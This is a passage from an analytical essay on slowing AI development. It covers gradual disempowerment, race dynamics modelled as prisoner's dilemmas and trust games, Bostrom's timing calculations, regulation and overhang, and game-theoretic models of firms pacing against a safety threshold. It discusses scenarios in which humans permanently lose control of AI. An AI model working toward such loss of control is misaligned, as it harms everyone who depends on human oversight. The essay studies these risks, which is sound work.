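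Amodei suggests that the political loss could be serious because democracy ultimately depends on the economy being unable to run without the population. If AI does most of the work, citizens lose that leverage, and a general strike, for example, would no longer be a threat.

Competition could defeat restraint even if nobody wanted it to, as in a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Suppose a hundred business owners can each hand more of their work to AI. Each owner who does so gains 5 but causes harm worth 10, spread equally across all hundred. The owner's own share of that harm is only 0.1, so each is better off handing over the work, whatever the others do. But if all hundred do it, each gains 5 and suffers harm worth 10, even though no one's decision looked reckless.

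Most proposed limits on AI would miss harm that builds up over many small releases. The blocking power that Amodei proposes, for example, applies only above certain ability thresholds, and a model that handles insurance claims slightly better than the last one would cross none of them. Each release looks harmless compared with the one before it, and nobody has the job of comparing current conditions with those of ten years earlier.

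The argument is a forecast, and people may notice a gradual loss sooner than its proponents assume. Americans have voted against data centres without a disaster to prompt them. But neighbours can vote on a data centre because it needs land and a permit. There is usually no vote when a firm gives its claims department's work to a model.

### The reply that racing makes rivals race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond to the belief that a country, usually the United States, serves its own interest by racing to build AGI first. By AGI they mean AI that can act on its own over long periods and matches the most capable people at every kind of mental work. People who hold this belief assume that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else.

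Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of an AI race would come to dominate its rivals. A small lead may not be enough, and a country might need AI at level 30 while its rivals were still at level 15. Military strength also depends on having large numbers of weapons, which even a brilliant AI can't manufacture overnight while robotics lags. A rival that feared domination could steal the model, sabotage the project or bomb the data centre. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the leader might gain a huge lead, but it would also be more likely to lose control of its own systems, and then no country would hold the advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't consider these arguments conclusive.

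They also think racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit. If it doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Much of their work is measuring danger, which is of little use if nobody can stop development when they find serious danger. Even if AI did what its makers intend, other dangers would remain, including misuse, war to prevent a rival's victory, and the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

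The two philosophers score each outcome for one side and revise the scores as their argument proceeds. They ask readers to rely on the order of the scores rather than the exact numbers.

| Outcome for one side | The case for racing | After counting the extra danger | After doubting the prize | After adding cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races, the rival holds back | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
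| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back, the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, racing scores higher whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With the prize reduced, racing scores the same as holding back if the rival holds back, and higher if the rival races, so a cautious government would still race. In the last column, the benefits of cooperation raise the score for holding back together to 5. Each side then does best by matching the other, which makes it a trust game. The benefits of cooperation include shared safety research and a lower risk of war, and the case for restraint depends on whether rivals could really secure them.

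Even in the last column, a country does better to race if its rival is racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race no matter what, though they suggest that human extinction might be worse than a rival's victory. But they reject the assumption that a rival is certain to race. A country that races gives its rival a reason to fear domination and to conclude that mutual restraint is hopeless, so the belief that the rival will never stop can be self-fulfilling.

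In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought that no such race had yet begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. That view is harder to defend now. Alberto recounts that Trump, when he refused a slowdown, said that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei asked for cooperation with China but also wanted the United States to keep limiting China's supply of chips. He sees the limits as a way to gain time for caution, but they looked like part of the race to the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called his proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. This is the kind of reaction they had warned about.

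Their reply works less well for companies. A company can profit from being first without dominating the world, since a larger market share is enough, so doubts about a decisive advantage won't persuade it to wait. But companies in one country, unlike rival countries, have a government that can bind them all at once. Karpf makes this point against the idea that AI's future is inevitable, arguing that technology tends to go where the money is and that rules change where the money is.

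Gradual dependence on AI would be harder to stop, because even if the leading developers agreed to slow down and kept their word, thousands of other firms would go on replacing staff with the models they already had.

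## The view that holding AI back would cost people more than it protects

A society could understand the dangers of AI, have the means to slow it down, and still choose not to, because people also value what AI might give them. Someone with a fatal illness may want the technology sooner even if every rival company and country agreed to wait. Others object that slowing down would entrench a few large firms, let authoritarian states take the lead, or make later progress more sudden and dangerous.

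### Deaths during a delay

About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, could cure these diseases and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a heart patient who will die without treatment and is deciding whether to have an operation that could also kill them.

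His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. It counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If AI cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching then lengthens the average life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. The limit is this high because of the assumed 1,400 years. If AI gave people only 20 extra years, it would drop to about 33 per cent.

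Few people propose never building superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it would almost certainly kill everyone and want a worldwide ban with no end date, but Bostrom thinks even they seem to favour building it after a very long delay. So he also works out how long to wait. On his assumptions, 2.5 per cent of people die in each year of waiting, while safety research may make the launch less dangerous.

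Suppose a launch today has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and each year of safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Waiting a year cuts the risk to 18 per cent, which saves 2 people in every 100. During that year 2.5 in every 100 die, but about a fifth of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so the delay causes about 2 extra deaths per 100 people, roughly cancelling the gain. If the risk today is 50 per cent, the first year of research saves 5 people in 100 and the delay causes little more than 1 extra death, so waiting is clearly better.

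Bostrom's formula for the best delay, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the answer is negative, it is best to launch at once. Removing a tenth of the risk each year makes r about 0.105, so the best delay is about eight months for a 20 per cent risk and about nine years for a 50 per cent risk. The same assumptions give these chances that an average person lives through both the wait and the launch:

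| Risk of launching today | Effect of each year's research | Launch now | Launch in 5 years | Launch in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 80% | 71% | 62% |
| 20% | Removes a tenth of the remaining risk | 80% | 78% | 72% |
| 20% | Halves the remaining risk | 80% | 88% | 78% |
| 50% | None | 50% | 44% | 39% |
| 50% | Removes a tenth of the remaining risk | 50% | 62% | 64% |

If only the remaining years of people now alive are counted, even a 50 per cent risk is no reason to wait if waiting doesn't reduce it. The case for delay therefore depends on how well safety researchers use the time.

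Bostrom expects them to use it best near the end, when they can study the finished system instead of guessing what it will be like. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning develop the technology quickly, then pause for months or perhaps a few years before deploying it fully. This is a demanding form of restraint, because the developer would have to leave a finished and immensely valuable system unused while its rivals caught up.

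Nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) separates the danger of operating a model, which grows with time, from the danger of moving to a stronger model, which doesn't depend on how quickly the move happens. Slowing down without doing more safety research therefore slightly increases the total danger.

Gan, an economist, then builds a scenario from the AI Futures Project's guesses. AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming the top human experts in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control of it. The chance falls to 8 per cent if the developer spends a year on safety research alone, then develops AI as in the original scenario with its spare computing power still going to safety. That result holds even if the research is only about 70 per cent as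 productive as the scenario assumes. If the research is less than about 57 per cent as productive, no plan can keep the risk under Gan's chosen limit without delaying AI by more than a year.

### Objections to the calculation

Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* leaves out future generations. He showed in 2003 that if they count, even very long delays can be worthwhile, provided they make extinction less likely. In the online discussion of the paper, he said he would not endorse its narrower standpoint all things considered. He also admits that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. When he allows for this caution, the best delays get somewhat longer.

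*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a planner acting for everyone's welfare should accept a one-off risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28 per cent. This is probably so far below Bostrom's 97 per cent because Bostrom counts centuries of extra life for people now alive, while the paper weighs extinction against higher consumption. Neither calculation shows what people would choose, because that depends on whether they believe in the extra centuries and how much they care about their descendants.

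Bostrom thinks that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want AI sooner, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. But people's preferences don't always match his calculation. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58 and worries about being killed by AI before 65, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Older people may also accept a delay for the sake of their grandchildren, although Bostrom replies that younger people have parents and grandparents they want to save.

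The best practical reply is that slowing the development of new models would leave existing ones in use. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) argues that today's models alone could still transform medicine, so patients would lose from a delay only what stronger models would have added. That loss could still be large if superintelligence would do what Bostrom expects.

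A drug candidate also typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European approval process, Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He expects AI's biggest humanitarian benefits to come from medicine, but he also expects AI to overload the approval process unless governments reform it. If he is right, faster approval might save more lives over the next few years than developing AI a few months sooner.

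### Rules that large firms can afford

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, raises another objection, that AI rules would favor large companies. Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when rules end up serving the companies they were meant to control. Sacks repeated the charge after Amodei proposed new laws in November 2026. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes him as saying that the rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. For example, a $10 million audit would be trivial for a company with billions in revenue but could ruin a startup.

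Sacks sees a harm beyond higher prices. He says AI is too powerful to centralise, so rules that left two or three companies in control would threaten the freedom they were meant to protect.

Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the largest companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. The tests he proposed in June 2026 would apply only to models above a threshold of computing power and would cover only four kinds of risk. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, concedes that large restaurant chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do. But San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, and customers are better off with the rules than without them.

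Exemptions largely answer the worry about small startups, but a company trying to catch up with the leaders would have to start paying the costs just as it became a serious competitor. By then, though, it would probably be spending so much on training that the cost of an audit would hardly matter. Exemptions also create a safety problem, since people can download some small models and remove their safeguards.

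Anthropic may well benefit from rules it supports, but that doesn't make the rules bad. The charge of self-interest probably matters more for whether people accept the rules. If voters and politicians believe a warning about AI is a sales tactic, they have an easy reason to ignore it.

### Handing the lead to authoritarian states

Competition between countries might make restraint worse than useless. If only the more careful countries slow down, the most powerful AI may end up with governments that use it to watch and control their citizens. Sacks argues that an AI regulator would handicap the United States because China would not accept the same limits. Amodei shares part of this worry. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote in January 2026 that China was the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI, and that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me".

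Sacks gained some evidence in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model. In blind tests of coding for websites and apps, it beat the leading models that Anthropic and OpenAI then had on sale, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Kimi K3 also cost roughly 40 per cent less. But the tests covered only one kind of coding, and American companies had stronger unreleased models.

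Kahn points out that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. The United States also won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material. These examples show that a country can regulate a technology and still lead in it, but neither set of rules was meant to slow the technology as a whole.

A better reply is that the leading country can slow down and still stay ahead if the delay is shorter than its lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped advancing. Zvi notes that even Amodei thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive, partly because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he warns that close competition leaves little room for it, and that a ban exempting national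 security could move the work into the military, where the public would see less of it.

### Whether a pause stores up a jump

Bostrom also worries that companies could make very rapid progress after a pause if chip makers and researchers keep improving hardware and methods while companies are forbidden to train stronger models. Researchers call this stored-up progress an overhang. If the available computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, it would grow fourfold during a one-year pause and about a thousandfold in five years. Society would then have less time to adapt to each new level of ability than if AI had advanced steadily.

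Heninger found only one case close to an overhang in several hundred graphs of technological progress (*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, 2023). The land speed record stopped rising in 1939 because of the Second World War. Engineers meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and after someone put one in a car in 1963, the record rose extremely fast for two years but did not quite return to its earlier trend. Optical cable performance also stalled and then caught up, but it stalled because the next design needed three difficult changes at once, not because anyone had banned the work.

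Heninger suggests several reasons for this. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and skilled workers leave a field that looks unpromising, and the workers are slow to come back. AI is also one of the main markets for advanced chips, so halting AI would slow improvements in chips.

That last reason is weaker if companies stop training stronger models but keep selling the ones they have. Customers would still pay for computing power, and chip makers would still have a reason to expand. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, reported that leading AI companies feared they had bought too little computing power, so they would probably have plenty of other uses for their chips during a pause. When the pause ended, they could move those chips back to training and buy or rent more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*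 (2026) estimates that the leading companies use less than half of the world's AI computing power. A narrow pause would be easier for users to accept, but it might lead to a larger jump in AI capabilities afterward.

How the pause ends matters a lot. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* distinguishes a limit that a government lifts suddenly from one it lifts gradually. In Gan's scenario, the developer resumes at its original pace, which now requires only an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and uses some of the rest for safety research. Growth in computing power then makes resuming safer, but only if somebody enforces that pace.

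Heninger answers the fear of a jump after a ban by arguing that temporary bans tend to last, because the people who won the ban are still there when it is due to expire, while the industry that opposed it has become weaker. This supports another of Bostrom's fears, that a brief halt could become permanent and nobody would ever get the benefits. The two dangers can't both happen in full, since there is no jump if the ban never ends.

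### Which limits people would accept

If people weigh the benefits of AI against its dangers, they will probably resist limits that take a lot from them and tolerate limits that take little. A rule that delays the next model by three months, or requires testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons, takes almost nothing from an ordinary user. A general halt would take far more, particularly if it removed services that people already rely on. 80,000 Hours found that many people who hear "slow down AI" imagine ChatGPT being switched off, which may make even modest limits sound like a large loss.

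The conduct of companies and governments offers some indirect support for this view. During OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay, both companies kept selling their existing models. But when the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, Britain began to study how losing the best American models would affect its economy. Kahn reports that the British government was also spending £500 million on a fund to develop its own AI. The comparison is imperfect because the companies chose their delays, while a foreign government imposed the restriction on Britain. The local votes against data centres also fit this view, since residents could reject a building without losing access to any model.

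But people sometimes accept limits that lead to a great many deaths, such as the ban on strep A vaccine trials. Patients who might have benefited could not know that a vaccine would have saved them, and the harm from delaying AI could be just as hard to see. Amodei admits that AI companies have not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world, so most people cannot point to a cure that a slowdown would take away. People would probably resist a slowdown more if AI produced a cure.

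The limits that people accept most easily may also protect them least. In the version of Gan's plan that cuts the risk to 8 per cent, customers get no AI services for 30 months. They lose only 13 per cent of the total value over five years, because the later services are so much better, but few governments could ask voters to wait that long. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, doing seven and a half months of it before development resumes would be enough to stay under Gan's limit and would cut the loss to about 4 per cent.

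## When slowing down is in a competitor's own interest

A limit on AI needs public support and has to hold up under competition. A rival won't necessarily build what a careful developer leaves alone, because going ahead may not benefit the rival. Whether it does depends on how dangerous the technology is and on what the rival expects everyone else to do.

### A small game with a chance of disaster

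Grace models this with two players who each decide whether to build a powerful AI. Building costs 1 unit. A player that builds alone takes 10 units from the other, and if both build, neither takes anything. If at least one player builds, there is a probability p that the AI destroys everything, in which case both players lose 10 units.

If both hold back, each gets 0. A player that builds alone pays 1, gains 10 with probability 1 − p and loses 10 with probability p, so on average it gets

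−1 + 10(1 − p) − 10p = 9 − 20p.

If both build, each loses 1 for certain and another 10 with probability p, for an expected payoff of −1 − 10p. A player that holds back while the other builds always loses 10, either to the rival or to the disaster.

| What the players do | Average payoff to one player | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It builds, the other holds back | 9 − 20p | 5 | −1 | −10 |
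| Both build | −1 − 10p | −3 | −6 | −10.5 |
| It holds back, the other builds | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

If your rival holds back, building is better for you only when 9 − 20p is more than 0, so p must be below 0.45. If your rival builds, building is better for you when −1 − 10p is more than −10, so p must be below 0.9.

When p is below 0.45, each player builds regardless of what the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the argument that "they will build it anyway" is correct. Between 0.45 and 0.9, each player does best to copy the other, which makes it a trust game. The argument is then a guess about what the rival expects, and the rival may be making the same guess. Above 0.9, neither builds even if the other does.

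A player in the middle range doesn't need to be certain of its rival. If h is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is the better choice when

h > 0.9/p − 1.

The more dangerous both players think AI is, the less they have to trust each other. At p = 0.5, a player must be at least 80 per cent sure that the other will slow down. This threshold falls to 50 per cent at p = 0.6 and 20 per cent at p = 0.75.

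### How the stakes move the thresholds

The figure of 0.45 comes from made-up stakes. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, gives a more general rule. Let W be what a player gains by winning and D what it loses in a disaster, both compared with nobody building. A mutual pause becomes stable once the chance of disaster is above

W / (W + D).

In Grace's game, a lone winner gains 9 and a lone builder that causes a disaster loses 11, so building alone has a positive expected payoff only if the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent. That threshold falls to 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

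The rule doesn't include the harm of losing the race. If the loser in Grace's game lost 20 instead of 10, the upper threshold would rise from 0.9 to 0.95, making it harder to justify holding back alone, but the lower threshold would stay at 0.45. Fear of a Chinese victory is therefore a reason for the United States not to stop alone, but it gives neither country a reason to break a pause that the other is keeping. Each would want to be surer that the other was keeping it, though. At p = 0.5, the confidence needed would rise from 80 to 90 per cent.

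According to the same post, Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 per cent chance is just enough to create a trust game. A commenter objected that someone who expects superintelligence to make people live almost forever might value winning about as much as they fear disaster, which would raise the threshold to 50 per cent. The author replied that this may well describe the heads of AI companies, though probably not government officials. The objection is strongest against a permanent ban, since a healthy person would lose only a small part of that long life to a pause of a few years.

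Some leaders talk as if they were in a trust game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Neither man gave anything up by saying so, and a company that wanted to keep racing could safely say the same, because the condition was unlikely to be met.

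Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the trust game also fits the contest between countries. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. If so, a race would carry serious risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the technology, both of which such states should want to avoid. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that adding shared risks that accumulate to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

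Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) are less hopeful in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model for the research organisation RAND, countries tend to speed up when the advantage of being first is larger than the harm they expect from haste. When the expected harm is larger, cooperation becomes more stable, but the countries may still race. As in the middle range of Grace's game, a bad outcome and a good one are then both possible.

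### What rivals know about each other

Builders also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the first formal model of an AI race. Each team's ability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and the team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety builds the first AI, which is safe with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, on a scale from 0 to 1, is how much a team minds another team winning, where 1 means it minds this as much as a disaster.

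The surprising result concerns information. Applying the model's formulas with μ = 2, so that ability matters twice as much as precautions, gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

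A team that doesn't know how capable it or its rivals are has no particular reason to think it is about to lose, but one that knows it is weak can make up for it only by taking risks. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader gives up more safety the smaller its lead over the second team. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3, and so accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

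Ignorance isn't always better than partial knowledge in practice. Armstrong and colleagues admit that secrecy can make it harder to build trust if the teams need an agreement. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart in ability, and more when they learn they are close. If the leading American companies are as close together as Amodei thinks, revealing their abilities would probably make them compete harder.

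The teams in this model also choose their precautions only once, so the model can't show whether a team would become more careful after seeing a rival do so.

### When one side is ahead

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when two states would each choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. Four things matter in their model:

- the capability gap, which is how far one state is ahead
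- the winner's advantage, from 0 if the loser shares fully in the benefits to 1 if the winner takes everything
- the cost of losing control of the AI, where a safe win is worth 1
- uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence

A state can race to develop AI or pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the state wins, a rough figure based on surveys of researchers, while pausing carries none. Racing against a rival that pauses improves a state's chance of winning, but if control of the AI is lost, both states suffer.

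Let q be the rival's chance of winning if both states follow the same policy, and let C be the harm from losing control. If the winner's advantage is 1 and uncertainty is low (0.1 in the model), a state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when C is at least 5.2q − 1. It prefers to pause even if the rival races when C is at least 19.7q − 1.

If two states are level, q is 0.5. If they are far apart, suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both do the same thing.

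| Cost of losing control | States that are level | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.4 to 1.6 | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 1.6 to 3.6 | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 3.6 to 8.9 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues distinguish four cases. In Preemption both competitors race, in Safe Harmony both pause, and in Trust either outcome is stable. The fourth case, Subversion, best supports people who fear replacement. The leader is confident enough to pause, and the laggard cuts corners in the meantime, raising its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent.

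Subversion stops once the laggard is afraid enough of losing control, and it may also require a bitter rivalry. In another model, from *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), when competitors are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

Pausing is also easier when winning brings a smaller advantage. If the winner's advantage drops from 1 to 0.7, evenly matched states can sustain a mutual pause once losing control is 0.8 times as bad as winning is good, down from 1.6 times. A government that shared Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about a decisive advantage would therefore need less fear of catastrophe to accept a pause.

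But the word "moratorium" makes this result sound stronger than it is. In this model, two states that pause can still win, each with its usual chance, and the winner builds superintelligence safely, which is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban. If a pause meant that neither state ever built superintelligence, and each valued that outcome no more than losing, catastrophe would have to be about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good before evenly matched states could trust each other to stop.

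Roussel and colleagues think leaders' fear of losing control is rising, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. This evidence shows that the concern has spread, but not whether it is strong enough to meet the thresholds. A government can found an institute without believing that catastrophe would be several times as bad as winning is good.

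### A race against a safety threshold

In the models so far, players choose once, but companies can slow down, see what their rivals do, and speed up again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) presents a model that allows for this. It is the most useful model for AI companies because it includes what Amodei calls pacing.

Two firms each choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research and public institutions improve at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, and they determine the safety threshold, the level of ability that society can currently handle. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, disaster can strike at any moment. The probability of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, stays the same or grows as the firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster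 permanently ends both firms' profits.

A firm's profit grows with its own ability, A, and shrinks with its rival's, B. The firm earns e^(αA − βB) per unit of time, where β is smaller than α. Firms discount future profits at a rate r.

In this model, pacing means moving along the safety threshold at speed g. Profits grow at g(α − β) if both firms pace and at α − β if both race. Racing together therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to their growth but exposes them to the hazard. Both firms are better off pacing if the hazard is larger than that gain.

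A firm gives up more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. If the leader slows while its rival races to catch up, the rival's progress keeps reducing the leader's profits, so the leader gives up (1 − g)α in growth. When the hazard is larger than this, the leader gains by slowing for a while, even if its rival always races.

These comparisons give the two cutoffs. When the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as attractive as it is under the growing hazard.

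| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, and no permanent pacing |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, and no permanent racing |

The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so it depends on how much a rival's progress hurts a firm. If a rival's progress did no harm, the gap would close, and firms would either all want to race or all want to pace. Trust matters because rivals can take business from each other.

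Take α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3, with an effective hazard of 0.9. The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0, so the firms are in the middle range. The value of pacing forever, as a multiple of the profit a firm now earns in one unit of time, is

1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1 / 2.5 = 0.40,

and the value of racing forever is

1 / (r − (α − β) + 0.9) = 1 / 2.9 = 0.345.

Pacing is worth 16 per cent more to each firm than racing. If the hazard is constant, a race has a 59 per cent chance of ending in disaster within one unit of time. Yet racing and pacing are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its plan alone. The firms' technology and finances don't determine which of the two happens.

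Fudenberg and Koh show what a leading firm could gain or lose by trying to move from racing to pacing. The leader is exactly at the threshold, with an ability of 0.20, and the follower is at 0.10. If the leader races from the start, it ends up with 0.345. If it paces until the follower catches up, it ends up with 0.370 if the follower then paces too, and 0.340 if the follower keeps racing. Trying therefore gains the leader 0.025 if the follower joins in and loses it 0.005 if not. On these numbers, the leader should try if it sees even a one-in-five chance that its rival will follow.

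The leader risks little in the attempt only because its lead is small. With a lead of more than about 0.29, it would rather race than wait, even if it knew that the follower would pace with it once they were level. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, a clear leader is in the best position to be careful. The results differ because a leader that pauses in Roussel's model keeps a good chance of winning, while one that paces in Fudenberg and Koh's lets the follower draw level. If Anthropic and OpenAI are as far ahead as Alberto thinks, they would find it easier to accept a slowdown that preserved the order of the companies than one that let the rest catch up. The other companies would have the opposite preference.

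Starting a pause early also matters, because a model already above the threshold stays dangerous during the pause until safety catches up. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two level firms would wait only about 0.12 units of time for safety to catch up. Once they had raced past the threshold for that long, each would do better to keep racing. So a company that cares only about profit might have less reason to pause if it believes AI has already gone well beyond what society can handle than if it believes the danger is just beginning.

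When safety research advances faster, a firm gives up less by keeping pace with it. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 0.8. A constant hazard of 0.9 is then above both, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises gently enough beyond the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium however fast safety research advances.

Two firms can also sustain pacing through a threat that if either starts racing, both will race forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, for a wide range of profit functions and a hazard that isn't too high, this threat works exactly when pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as racing. Rivals' worrying willingness to race can therefore help keep them slow, provided each can see what the other is doing.

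### Models that rivals can't see

Fudenberg and Koh model internal deployment by assuming that a firm's work becomes visible only after a lag L, when the firm releases it. A firm that secretly stops pacing can then race for a time L before its rival notices. By then it has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even if the rival starts racing at once.

With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, the value of cheating is

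1/2.4 − (1/2.4 − 1/2.9) × e^(−2.4L).

| Time before the rival notices (L) | Value of cheating | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.400 |
| 0.25 | 0.377 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.395 | 0.400 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.400 |

The two values are equal at a lag of about 0.61, which the paper calls L*. If firms can hide their work for longer than this, pacing collapses even though both firms would prefer it. On this scale, a racing firm can multiply its profits about sevenfold in one unit of time while its rival stands still. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium whatever the lag, so secrecy does not undermine it.

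A company may therefore gain by letting outsiders see its internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of an evaluator such as METR working within a company to track that progress. This shortens the lag only if competitors soon learn what the evaluator finds, so Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence limit how much this kind of access can help.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge of rivals makes races more dangerous, but the two models concern different kinds of knowledge. A firm may have to cut corners when it learns how strong its rival is, but it can safely slow down when it learns that its rival has done so. Real evaluations tend to reveal both, because a report on how fast a company is moving also shows how far along it is.

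Whether competing firms stop racing can depend on how quickly they learn of each other's decisions. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can't restart once they stop. In their model, the danger comes from advancing, so it ends when every firm stops. If firms see each other's decisions immediately and know that all of them are rational, they stop by a definite point. If they learn of those decisions slowly enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium.

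They then suppose that each firm might be either rational or a type that never stops, like the rival described by the sceptic who told Scientific American that Musk would never slow down. In one of their examples, stopping together is worth 10 and racing forever about 1.2, and a firm learns on average after two units of time that its rival has stopped. If each firm thinks the other has less than about a 9 per cent chance of being rational, they race until disaster. Between 9 and 17 per cent, they may stop at once or race. Above 17 per cent, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

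Those requirements are low, but this example makes stopping far more valuable than racing, while pacing in the September example is worth only 16 per cent more. Neither paper estimates the values from real companies' accounts, so their results can't be used to work out how much trust AI companies need.

Suppose each firm sees an 8 per cent chance that the other is rational, and news of whether the other has stopped arrives slowly. The firms can agree to stop at a set time, because waiting for that news would take too long. If the average delay falls below about 2.3 units of time, each firm prefers to wait for the other to stop first, and the agreement breaks down. Stopping first and relying on a rational rival to follow becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.6. Partial transparency can therefore be worse than either secrecy or near-immediate disclosure, at least when trust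 is low.

### What the models leave out

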